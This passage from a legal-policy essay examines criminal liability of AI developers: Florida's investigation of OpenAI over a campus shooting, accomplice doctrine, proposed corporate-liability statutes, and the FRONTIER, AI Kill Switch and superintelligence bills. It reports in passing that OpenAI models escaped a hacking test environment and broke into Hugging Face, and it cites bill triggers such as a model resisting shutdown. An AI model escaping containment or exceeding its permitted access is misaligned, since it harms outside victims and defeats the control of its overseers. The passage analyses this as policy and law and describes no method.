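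Tucker reported on September 24 that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation of the intrusions. By early December, no federal investigation of a developer was publicly known, though one could exist, because the Justice Department often investigates in secret before filing charges. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, thinks the department has statutes it could use against reckless testing, and that its decision would depend on whether prosecutors wanted to make an example of a company.

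Others have been more active. Hawley opened his own inquiry on September 10 and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware served its own subpoena by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

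Federal prosecutors have good reasons to hold back. Most of what the public knows about these intrusions comes from the companies, and several of the victims learned of them only because a developer told them. If the Justice Department charged the first companies to come forward, others would be less willing to search their records. Its Criminal Division promises not to prosecute companies that promptly report their own misconduct to it, cooperate and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Publishing a blog post doesn't satisfy that policy, but the policy's reasoning applies here too.

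The greatest criminal risk for AI company executives may come from what they do after an intrusion. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a felony after he hid a 2016 data breach. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia, but delay alone is neither concealment nor a federal crime. Prosecutors could, however, charge an executive who lied to Hawley's investigators or destroyed test records to keep them from a federal agency, and they wouldn't have to decide whether an AI agent can intend anything.

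## Criminal liability for crimes that users commit with a chatbot

Unlike the 2026 break-ins, a crime that someone plans with a chatbot's help has an obvious criminal, the user. Prosecutors then have to decide whether the company that runs the chatbot was an accomplice. Florida prosecutors have been examining that question since April 2026, because the suspect in a mass shooting at Florida State University (FSU) allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it.

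### What makes someone an accomplice

An accomplice helps another person commit a crime, knows what that person is going to do and wants the crime to succeed. The help can be slight and can consist only of words. A bank clerk who tells a robber when the guard goes to lunch is an accomplice if he wants the bank robbed, but not if he thinks he is chatting with a customer.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that prosecutors usually have to prove a more demanding state of mind against an accomplice than against the person who committed the crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a man had joined a marijuana deal in which someone fired a gun. The Supreme Court held that he could be guilty of aiding an armed drug crime only if he had known about the gun early enough to walk away.

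Florida's statute on principals covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime that someone then commits or attempts. The helper becomes a principal in the first degree and faces the same punishment as the person they helped. The statute has no explicit intent requirement, but the state's courts impose one. In *Staten v. State* (1988), a case about a getaway driver, the Florida Supreme Court held that a principal must intend the crime to happen and do something to assist it.

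### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder and several counts of attempted murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, according to Schneider (2026) in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*.

After state prosecutors read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, Attorney General Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on April 21, 2026. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). At a press conference, he said the charge would be principal in first-degree murder and accused the chatbot of giving tactical advice on weapons, timing and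 location, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). He acknowledged that investigating a language model for possible crimes was "uncharted territory."

His office subpoenaed:

- policies and training materials, from March 2024 to April 2026, about users who threaten to harm others or themselves
- policies on cooperating with the police and reporting past, present or future crimes
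- charts of OpenAI's management on three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting, and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT
- the company's public statements about the shooting

OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, told Schneider that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" with information widely available on the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal. She said the company had volunteered information to the police and was still cooperating.

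Uthmeier later widened the investigation to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. The suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbors could hear a gunshot. The investigation was still open on September 8, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). No charges against OpenAI or its staff were publicly known by early December.

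### Whether a person in ChatGPT's place would be guilty

Uthmeier's comparison could be right about a person and still not show that OpenAI committed a crime.

Whether a person in the chatbot's place would be guilty depends on what Ikner revealed. Investigators say that Ikner asked about firearms, ammunition, when the campus was busy and where crowds gathered. A gun shop employee could innocently answer the firearms questions, and a campus tour guide could answer the ones about crowds. Someone who answered all of them in a row might become suspicious, but that wouldn't show that they knew about a crime, let alone wanted it to happen. If Ikner had written that he was going to shoot people and the person had replied with the busiest hour at the student union, a jury could easily infer intent. Uthmeier didn't say in his announcement whether Ikner disclosed such a plan.

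Answering questions can count as aid even if the information was public, as OpenAI says it was. A friend who looks up a homeowner's vacation dates on Facebook for a burglar is still helping the burglar. In the most relevant case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), victims' families sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that a hired killer had used to plan three murders in Maryland in 1993. A federal appeals court let the lawsuit go ahead despite the publisher's free speech defense. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that defense, that it meant to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and its service is mostly useful for things other than crime.

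The comparison is weakest on whose knowledge counts. ChatGPT isn't a person or an employee, so under ordinary corporate criminal law prosecutors would need to show that someone at OpenAI knew of Ikner's plan before the shooting and wanted it to succeed. Combining what different employees knew wouldn't help unless at least one of them had known something about Ikner. The published subpoena list covers policies and managers, but not staff messages about Ikner's account. The listed records could show that OpenAI had poor rules for handling threats and who was responsible for them, but they are unlikely to show that anyone wanted the shooting to happen.

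Uthmeier said in September that his office was examining what executives knew, intended and did (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). Those are the right questions under Florida law, so a murder charge is very unlikely unless investigators find something extraordinary.

### General awareness of misuse

Prosecutors could instead argue that OpenAI knew some of its users were planning violence, even if it had never heard of Ikner. The company would find that hard to deny, because it has hundreds of millions of users.

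The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case. A gunman from the Islamic State had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and a victim's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding terrorism. The companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money, and allegedly did too little to stop it. The justices ruled unanimously for the companies. They held that liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing, and found the companies had treated the terrorists much like any other users.

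Florida's lawyers could argue that Twitter carried other people's messages, whereas ChatGPT composes a new answer to each question. This difference makes the help more specific and weakens any defense based on Section 230, since ChatGPT's answers aren't simply users' posts, but it doesn't establish the missing intent. *Taamneh* was decided under a federal civil statute, so a Florida criminal court needn't follow it, though the state's own intent requirement leads to much the same result.

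Two federal prosecutions show that the government needs more than proof that a company knew its customers were committing crimes. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution ads to hide what was being sold and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two of its executives pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a jury convicted three others on at least some charges. FedEx, by contrast, shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings from officials. Prosecutors indicted the company in 2014 but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as everyone else, and the judge reportedly doubted that it had intended to break the law.

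Just Security infers that a court would look at how detailed the company's help was, whether that help mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had designed its business around them. The level of detail could count against an AI developer, but the other two factors favor it. A developer that sold fraudsters a chatbot without safeguards, and advertised it that way, would look much more like Backpage.

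Federal charges against a mainstream developer are unlikely for now. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that developers of "neutral tools, with no criminal intent" generally shouldn't be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about cryptocurrency software, but he also described the law as technology neutral.

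### A flagged conversation, a known defect and an ordinary answer

Suppose that OpenAI's software flags a conversation a week before a shooting, and an employee reads the user's plan to kill people at the student union but does nothing about it. In this case, someone at the company knows about the crime before it happens.

Doing nothing usually isn't aid, since American law rarely requires people to report a stranger's plans. But the company would also have kept answering the user's questions. The most useful precedent for a prosecutor may be *People v. Lauria* (1967), about a man who ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. A California appeals court refused to infer that he meant to further their business just because he knew about it. It suggested, however, that a supplier who knows his product will be used for a serious felony might be guilty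 based on that knowledge alone. *Lauria* was a conspiracy case from another state, so a Florida judge could ignore it.

Manslaughter would fit these facts better than murder. Florida's definition of manslaughter includes killing by "culpable negligence," roughly a reckless disregard for human life. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their teenage son killed four students with a gun they had bought him. Prosecutors didn't have to show that the parents wanted anyone to die. But parents have a legal duty to control their children, and a court would first have to decide that a company has a similar duty to control its customers.

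Prosecutors face different problems when a company knows that its safeguards are defective. For example, engineers might discover that ChatGPT's safeguards miss a violent plan if the user spreads it over several conversations, and executives might postpone the fix to meet a launch date. If nobody at the company knows about a particular attack, an accomplice charge fails, and prosecutors would have to show that the executives were criminally reckless.

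Indiana prosecutors brought criminal charges against Ford after three people died in a burning Pinto. They argued that executives knew the car's fuel tank was dangerous and didn't fix it because they wanted to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show.

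Prosecutors did better in *People v. Knoller* (2007), a California case about a woman whose two dogs killed a neighbor. The dogs had been involved in about 30 earlier incidents, and several people had told her to muzzle or train them. The state's supreme court held that she could be guilty of murder if she knew she was endangering someone's life, even if she didn't intend to harm anyone. So a developer that had linked several attacks to the same defect would be at much greater risk of conviction than one that had only seen the defect in a laboratory test. Even then, a defense lawyer would argue that the murderer's decision to kill, which had no equivalent in the Pinto case or *Knoller*, broke the chain of causation between the defect and the deaths.

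Ordinary factual answers are the easiest case. If someone who has given no sign of violence asks a receptionist or a chatbot when the student union is busiest, the answer does not make anyone an accomplice to a crime that person later commits. A law that punished such answers would give companies a reason to refuse questions about opening hours, ammunition or medicines from people with ordinary reasons to ask.

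### Florida's plan for corporate penalties

Because charging OpenAI is difficult, Uthmeier has proposed a new law. He argued on September 8 that a chatbot cannot be charged, but the corporation that designed, trained and profited from it can. *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that his plan would make a company liable if an AI product it owns, controls or distributes "participates in a crime." The law would apply to companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. A court could impose heavy fines, payments to victims and a monitor, or suspend the company's activity in Florida.

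Those penalties suit a company better than the ones for first-degree murder, which are death and life in prison. But Uthmeier's office released no full text and didn't say what the company would have to know or intend. If it wouldn't have to know or intend anything, a court could suspend ChatGPT across the state because one user deceived it. "Participates" is also unclear, and might cover a chatbot that corrected the spelling in a ransom note. Depending on how the final text defines control, "distributes" could cover an app store, or a bank that puts another company's chatbot on its website.

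Legislators could fix much of this by limiting liability to cases that involve both recklessness and serious harm. Unless someone calls a special session, they won't consider a bill until the regular session begins in March 2027.

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved on April 30, 2026, is an example of a narrower offense. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, says the bill would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence. As introduced in 2025, it applied only if the company knew of the risk or recklessly disregarded it, and it set a maximum fine of $100,000 per offense. Developers can at least tell which conversations they have to prevent, though civil liberties groups still consider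 the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senator Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), whose main offenses require intentional access. By October 1, 2026, they had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

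Press accounts of the standard differ. Hawley's plan was to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a lower standard for developers, who would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack. That is closer to negligence, because a company that never noticed an obvious danger could be guilty. For operators, 葉's summary combines knowledge and recklessness without making clear which one a prosecutor would have to prove.

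The difference would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI knew its models could hack, since it was testing how well they did it. Under the standard in 葉's account, the trial would be about whether its test environment was reasonably secure, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to attack an outside company. Under a recklessness standard, they would also have to show that OpenAI knew the risk of an escape and took it without good reason.

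The bill would also let state attorneys general pursue these cases. States don't normally prosecute federal crimes, so the courts might have to decide how far Congress can share the power to prosecute them. Murphy said executives could face prison if their products cause damage.

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at a September 30 hearing were less enthusiastic. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. Georgetown's Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them liable however careful they had been. He thought consumer protection and negligence law could already provide some accountability in civil courts. Congress had not passed the Hawley–Murphy bill by early December.

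### Slabe's case for liability for preventable harm

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who helped introduce workplace manslaughter offenses in Australia, proposes a broader crime in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026). Prosecutors would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a statutory threshold. They wouldn't have to prove what the system or any employee intended. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions to keep the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm.

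Slabe takes this structure from a 2023 British law. Under that law, a large organization is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it shows it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. The United States has a partial equivalent in banking. TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea included a charge of failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program.

Because Slabe's offense includes assistance, it could apply to a shooting as well as a hack. In a case like Ikner's, prosecutors would have to show that ChatGPT's answers materially assisted the attack, but they would not need to treat ChatGPT as a person. OpenAI would then have to prove that its precautions were reasonable, for example by showing how it detected violent plans and what its staff did about them.

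Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, has proposed treating a company's AI system more like an employee, so that its conduct counts as the company's. Slabe objects that this would ignore how careful the company had been and leave courts to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful behavior. Slabe also rejects strict criminal liability, because convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is meant to express.

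The reversed burden of proof is the part of the plan most likely to draw a constitutional challenge. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed states to make defendants prove some defenses, but prosecutors must still prove every element of the crime. A company would argue that the law is really punishing carelessness, so the government should have to prove it. Slabe's practical reason for the reversal is sound, since the company holds the test records. Congress could get a similar benefit by requiring developers to keep those records and hand them over, while leaving the burden on prosecutors.

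### Deterrence, disclosure and selective prosecution

Prosecutors can bring charges over harms that victims prefer not to sue over. After the break-in, Slabe notes, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. That made commercial sense for a smaller company, but it left nobody to test OpenAI's precautions in a public trial. A conviction also condemns the conduct, which a settlement doesn't, and a judge could order the company to withdraw a model or accept a supervised compliance program.

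Slabe concedes that offenses like this rarely produce convictions but hopes they will change how companies behave. That is plausible if executives know what they have to do, but a Florida developer reading Uthmeier's outline wouldn't know whether to improve its filters, report more users to the police or leave the state. Reporting more users also risks reporting innocent people. If a filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of a company's 100 million users, the company would report 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

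The way the offense is defined also affects what companies choose to learn. If guilt depends on knowledge, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to read fewer flagged conversations. Slabe's version avoids this, because a company that didn't look would have trouble proving it had been careful. But any of these offenses could make companies less willing to publish what they find, as could charges over the 2026 break-ins.

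Congress could bar prosecutors from using a company's prompt and truthful incident report against it, while still letting them prove the offense from other evidence. American pilots are similarly protected, and can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Selective prosecution is harder to prevent. Uthmeier, whom Governor Ron DeSantis appointed, was pursuing OpenAI while campaigning for the November 2026 election. That doesn't show the investigation is political, since two people died and the chat logs exist. But a prosecutor who can charge any company whose chatbot "participates" in a crime will have far more possible cases than staff can handle, and will have to choose among them. At the federal level, the administration would make that choice, and a judge has already found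 that it retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

Defendants can rarely get a case dismissed for selective prosecution. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), they need some evidence that prosecutors spared others in the same position before they can see the government's files on the question. Clear limits in the statute would protect companies better. A minimum level of harm would rule out most cases, and a published list of reasonable precautions would let a developer know before launch whether it was safe from prosecution. Uthmeier's outline has neither, and Slabe's has only the minimum level of harm.

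## Legal limits on executive power and the bills before Congress

Companies can challenge the government's use of its powers in court, but their chances of winning depend on how officials act. They have the most grounds to sue over a published rule and the fewest over an informal request.

### Public rules

Most challenges to federal rules rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which also created the public comment requirement. Under the act, a judge can cancel a rule that is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious," for example because the agency ignored important evidence. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they decide for themselves what the statute means.

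A company could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to shift power generation away from coal. A rule that required every frontier developer to get a license under the Defense Production Act would be an obvious target for the same argument.

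But the doctrine may be weaker in foreign affairs. When the Court struck down Trump's tariffs in 2026, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that it doesn't apply to foreign affairs. Officials would therefore have good reason to present a licensing rule as foreign policy.

Export controls are a large exception to ordinary court review. Congress exempted the Commerce Department's work under the 2018 export statute from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on public comment and judicial review. The department often asks for comments anyway, but a company can't use the Act to have a court strike down an export rule on the ground that officials ignored the evidence.

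### Private letters

The same exemption covers "is informed" letters such as the one Anthropic received in June. The company could have appealed to a senior Commerce official, but the order would have stayed in force unless that official agreed to suspend it.

Anthropic could still have argued in court that Commerce had no power to issue the order. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a similar exemption in an earlier export statute, partly because judges could still hear such arguments. These arguments rarely succeed. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared one to a "Hail Mary pass" and limited them to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition. The current export statute doesn't specifically prohibit controls on remote access, so Rozenshtein's doubt about whether using a model over the internet is an export might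 not be enough here, though it would matter in an ordinary APA case.

A constitutional claim would probably have done better. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow fair procedures when it takes someone's property. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Barack Obama's order to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing Obama's decision, but the D.C. Circuit let the company challenge the procedure behind it. The court held that officials should have shown the company their unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond.

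Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no evidence, which makes *Ralls* a useful precedent for the company. But in an emergency the government can often act first and hold a hearing later. The Supreme Court allowed this in a 1908 case about poultry that Chicago officials considered rotten. Courts have also long held that nobody has a guaranteed right to trade with foreigners. Even if Anthropic had won, a judge might only have ordered Commerce to share its evidence and hear the company's response, while the models stayed offline.

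Anthropic could also have argued that the export order was retaliation for its speech, as it did successfully in California over the supply chain designation. Retaliation would have been harder to prove for the export order, because officials could cite Amazon's report as an unrelated reason for it.

### Informal requests

If officials only ask a company to delay a model, a judge usually has no final decision to review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The main limit on such requests is the First Amendment, which the Supreme Court applied to informal pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

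After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). According to the NRA, she also told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they helped. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Vullo violated the First Amendment if the NRA's allegations were true. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they can't threaten a private company into punishing or suppressing speech. To tell persuasion from a threat, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the company felt threatened.

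OpenAI could have made part of this case over GPT-5.6, because the government clearly had power over the company, as the order against Anthropic had just shown. The rest would have depended on what officials said in private. OpenAI would also have had to show that releasing a model is a form of speech. Courts have protected published computer code, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. It is also not obvious that an official suppresses anyone's ideas by delaying a model because it can break into banks' computer systems.

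*Vullo* would be much more useful if officials made approval depend on a model's political answers. The Center for American Progress worries that the administration could make such demands in secret.

A company that proves coercion may still recover little. In 2025 an appeals court found Vullo personally immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. Customers would find it harder than developers to bring a case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a case brought partly by social media users, who couldn't show that pressure from officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had led to the removal of their posts. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 sooner would similarly have to show that OpenAI wouldn't have delayed it without government pressure.

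### Why companies may choose not to sue

Anthropic sued over its supply chain designation in March 2026 and was still in court in December. It negotiated over the export order, and both models were available again in eighteen days. A new model can be out of date within months, so a company could win a lawsuit after the product has lost most of its value. If officials lift an order before the court rules, the judge may dismiss the case as moot, although courts make an exception for disputes that keep recurring and end too quickly to review.

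A lawsuit might also reveal a model's weaknesses to attackers, or to investors shortly before a share sale. A company that won would still have to deal with the same officials over its next model.

Ball and Frazier suggest more positive reasons to cooperate. A developer doesn't want news reports that it skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks, and voluntary tests may convince Congress that it doesn't need mandatory ones. All of this can make silence a sensible business decision even if the government has acted unlawfully. It also leaves judges with few chances to decide what the government may do.

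### The argument for a statute

Critics of the present arrangement, including Rozenshtein, the Center for American Progress and the Cato Institute, want Congress to write a statute for frontier models. They argue that a statute would set clear standards, treat companies equally, allow courts to review decisions, and outlast any one administration.

Londoño complains that nobody outside the government knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous to release or what would have made it safe enough. A clear, published standard would let developers test their models before announcing a launch. But a statute can be vague too. In 1934 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to license broadcasters in the "public interest," and people have argued about what that means ever since.

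A general rule would also make favoritism easier to detect. If the law set one test for hacking ability, Anthropic could ask why officials restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5. Officials would still choose which models to examine first, so they could still treat companies unequally.

The strongest reason for a statute is that it can provide for court review. A judge can correct mistakes, and officials who expect review have reason to collect better evidence. But Congress has to provide for that review, and the June order was based on a statute that Congress had deliberately exempted from ordinary review. The argument therefore supports only a statute that provides for review, and a badly designed one could leave developers no better protected than they are now.

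A president can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. A company has little reason to spend years building a testing program if the next president may abandon the policy behind it. A statute is harder to undo and would also bind presidents whom its supporters distrust, but that durability is good only if the rule is.

### The case for discretion

A statute can let officials act quickly, just as discretion does. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend an airline's operating certificate immediately. The airline then has 48 hours to challenge the emergency finding before the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, which must decide within five days. Congress could create a similar process for AI.

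Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a full explanation of how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards would have helped attackers. But judges can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy is a weak reason to keep such decisions out of court.

The risk of writing a bad rule into law is harder to answer. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, compares it to website cookie notices. Hardly anyone thinks they work well, but replacing them is much harder than designing a better system at the start would have been. Klonick warns that AI companies' dramatic accounts of their own models could push Congress toward the wrong remedy. In Klonick's view, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face because OpenAI had lowered its safeguards and built a poor test environment. A kill switch wouldn't fix either problem. Klonick would prefer incident reports, independent audits, liability for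 harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal tests.

This is an objection to hasty legislation, but Klonick's alternatives would need legislation too. Congress could reduce the risk by adding an expiry date to a new law, as it did with the Defense Production Act, though people may then be unsure which powers are still in force.

In May 2026, Ball and Frazier proposed a plan that would not require new legislation. Developers would let Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models for two or three weeks before release, using published methods. If the tests revealed a serious threat, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA could draw on an existing emergency fund to help vulnerable organizations prepare. As an example of the risk, they imagined a developer releasing a strong hacking model days before an election, and losing candidates blaming it for the result.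 The plan suits cases where a willing developer's model would leave defenders short of time, but it gives the government no way to deal with a developer that refuses to take part.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on June 10, 2026, two days before Lutnick's letter, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Anthropic had previously backed laws that mostly require transparency, such as California's SB 53. Amodei now wanted outside experts to test every frontier model for dangers from hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research, which could make the other dangers grow faster.

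The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* quotes Amodei as writing that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. Under his proposal, a government agency could also withdraw a model already on sale, according to The Decoder. Amodei wanted this power to come with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions," but two days after the essay appeared, Commerce used a power that lacked such measures.

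Amodei modeled these inspections on those of the FAA, which checks aircraft before they carry passengers. The comparison is only partly convincing, because engineers understand why a wing breaks much better than anyone understands why an AI model misbehaves. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the company's policy framework, describes the company's plans for making society resilient to loss of control and automated research as "less developed." Officials would have a firmer basis for blocking a model that demonstrably hacks banks than one that might escape control.

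Amodei has a large stake in the outcome. Anthropic can afford extensive testing that a smaller competitor might not be able to. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The essay also advertised Anthropic's abilities. Amodei called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat to national security, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

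But the proposed power would apply to Anthropic's own models, which were among the most capable. Amodei also had an obvious reason to want protection from favoritism, since Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Still, the unexplained order two days later was good evidence that such protection was needed.

### How the main bills compare

Two House bills from 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act*, would let the government order companies to restrict or shut down models. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. Congress had passed none of the three by early December 2026.

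| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown, escaping control, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in losses | Superintelligence, or a trait that could lead to it |
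| Power | Commerce can restrict development, release or internal use for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days | Homeland Security can order a proportionate response, including a shutdown | A ban, a pause on advanced development, and a new department that approves models |
| Penalty for violations | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if willful | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |
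| Appeal | A hearing at Commerce, then a federal court in Washington once the order is final | Reconsideration by Homeland Security; review by the D.C. Circuit | None mentioned in the sponsors' summary |
| Status | H.R. 9925, introduced July 23; not enacted | Introduced July 23; not enacted | S. 5493, introduced in September; not enacted |

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan took this bill from their broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the most serious bipartisan effort so far. The bill is the closest of the three to what Amodei proposed. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its safety work. According to the Office of Rep.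 Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these assessors would see unredacted records and have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary.

Licensing would fix some of the problems with the auditors in Trump's September accord, because Commerce would set independence rules and could revoke licenses. But the bill protects assessors from almost all lawsuits. Victims could sue only over willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so an assessor that carelessly approved a dangerous model might lose its license but would owe them nothing.

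If Lutnick had issued the order against Fable 5 under the bill's emergency power, he would have had to explain the danger and state what Anthropic could do to get the order lifted. His June 12 letter did neither. Anthropic would probably have answered that rival models gave users the same help. The bill excludes publicly available information, but only if it comes from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so the company's best technical argument might not have counted.

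Court review would also come too late for a short ban. Commerce could begin with a provisional order, and could issue it without warning if the danger were urgent enough. The developer could demand a hearing within the department, which would have to share its evidence and justify the order. But judges couldn't review the order on ordinary legal grounds until Commerce made it final, and a provisional order can last 45 days. Commerce could therefore repeat the eighteen-day ban and withdraw it before any such review.

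The bill preserves claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but doesn't clearly preserve claims that officials used it to punish a particular company. A court might hear such a claim anyway, as the D.C. Circuit did with the procedural complaint in *Ralls*. The commerce secretary, a political appointee, would also have the final say, even over the department's own AI security chief. That does little to prevent the favoritism that Amodei fears. An early appeal to an independent board, like the one in aviation law, would help with both problems.

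The bill's best protection is a clause that makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. But officials could avoid the clause by citing foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick's letter did, and keep using export controls. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review "regardless of the authority used," which would close this gap.

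The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and another flaw is that Commerce could raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The bill would also displace California's SB 53 and similar state laws, so a mistake in the federal definition would be harder for states to correct.

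### The AI Kill Switch Act

Klonick treats this bill as part of Washington's reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The bill would require companies with at least $500 million in revenue from the most expensive AI systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems, and to report an incident within 15 days.

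Homeland Security could issue an order only after an incident, so the bill would give it no clear power over a flaw like the one in Fable 5. Klonick is right that the bill also fits the Hugging Face case poorly. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and lawyers could argue about whether a test continues once the models have escaped. It may not cover unreleased models, since it applies to technology that a company makes available to others.

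A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and expect a decision within five days, the same time limits as in aviation law. But the request would go to the official who issued the order, and if the official didn't answer, that would count as a refusal. The bill does let a company go straight to the D.C. Circuit, without the wait that the FRONTIER Act requires.

### The superintelligence ban

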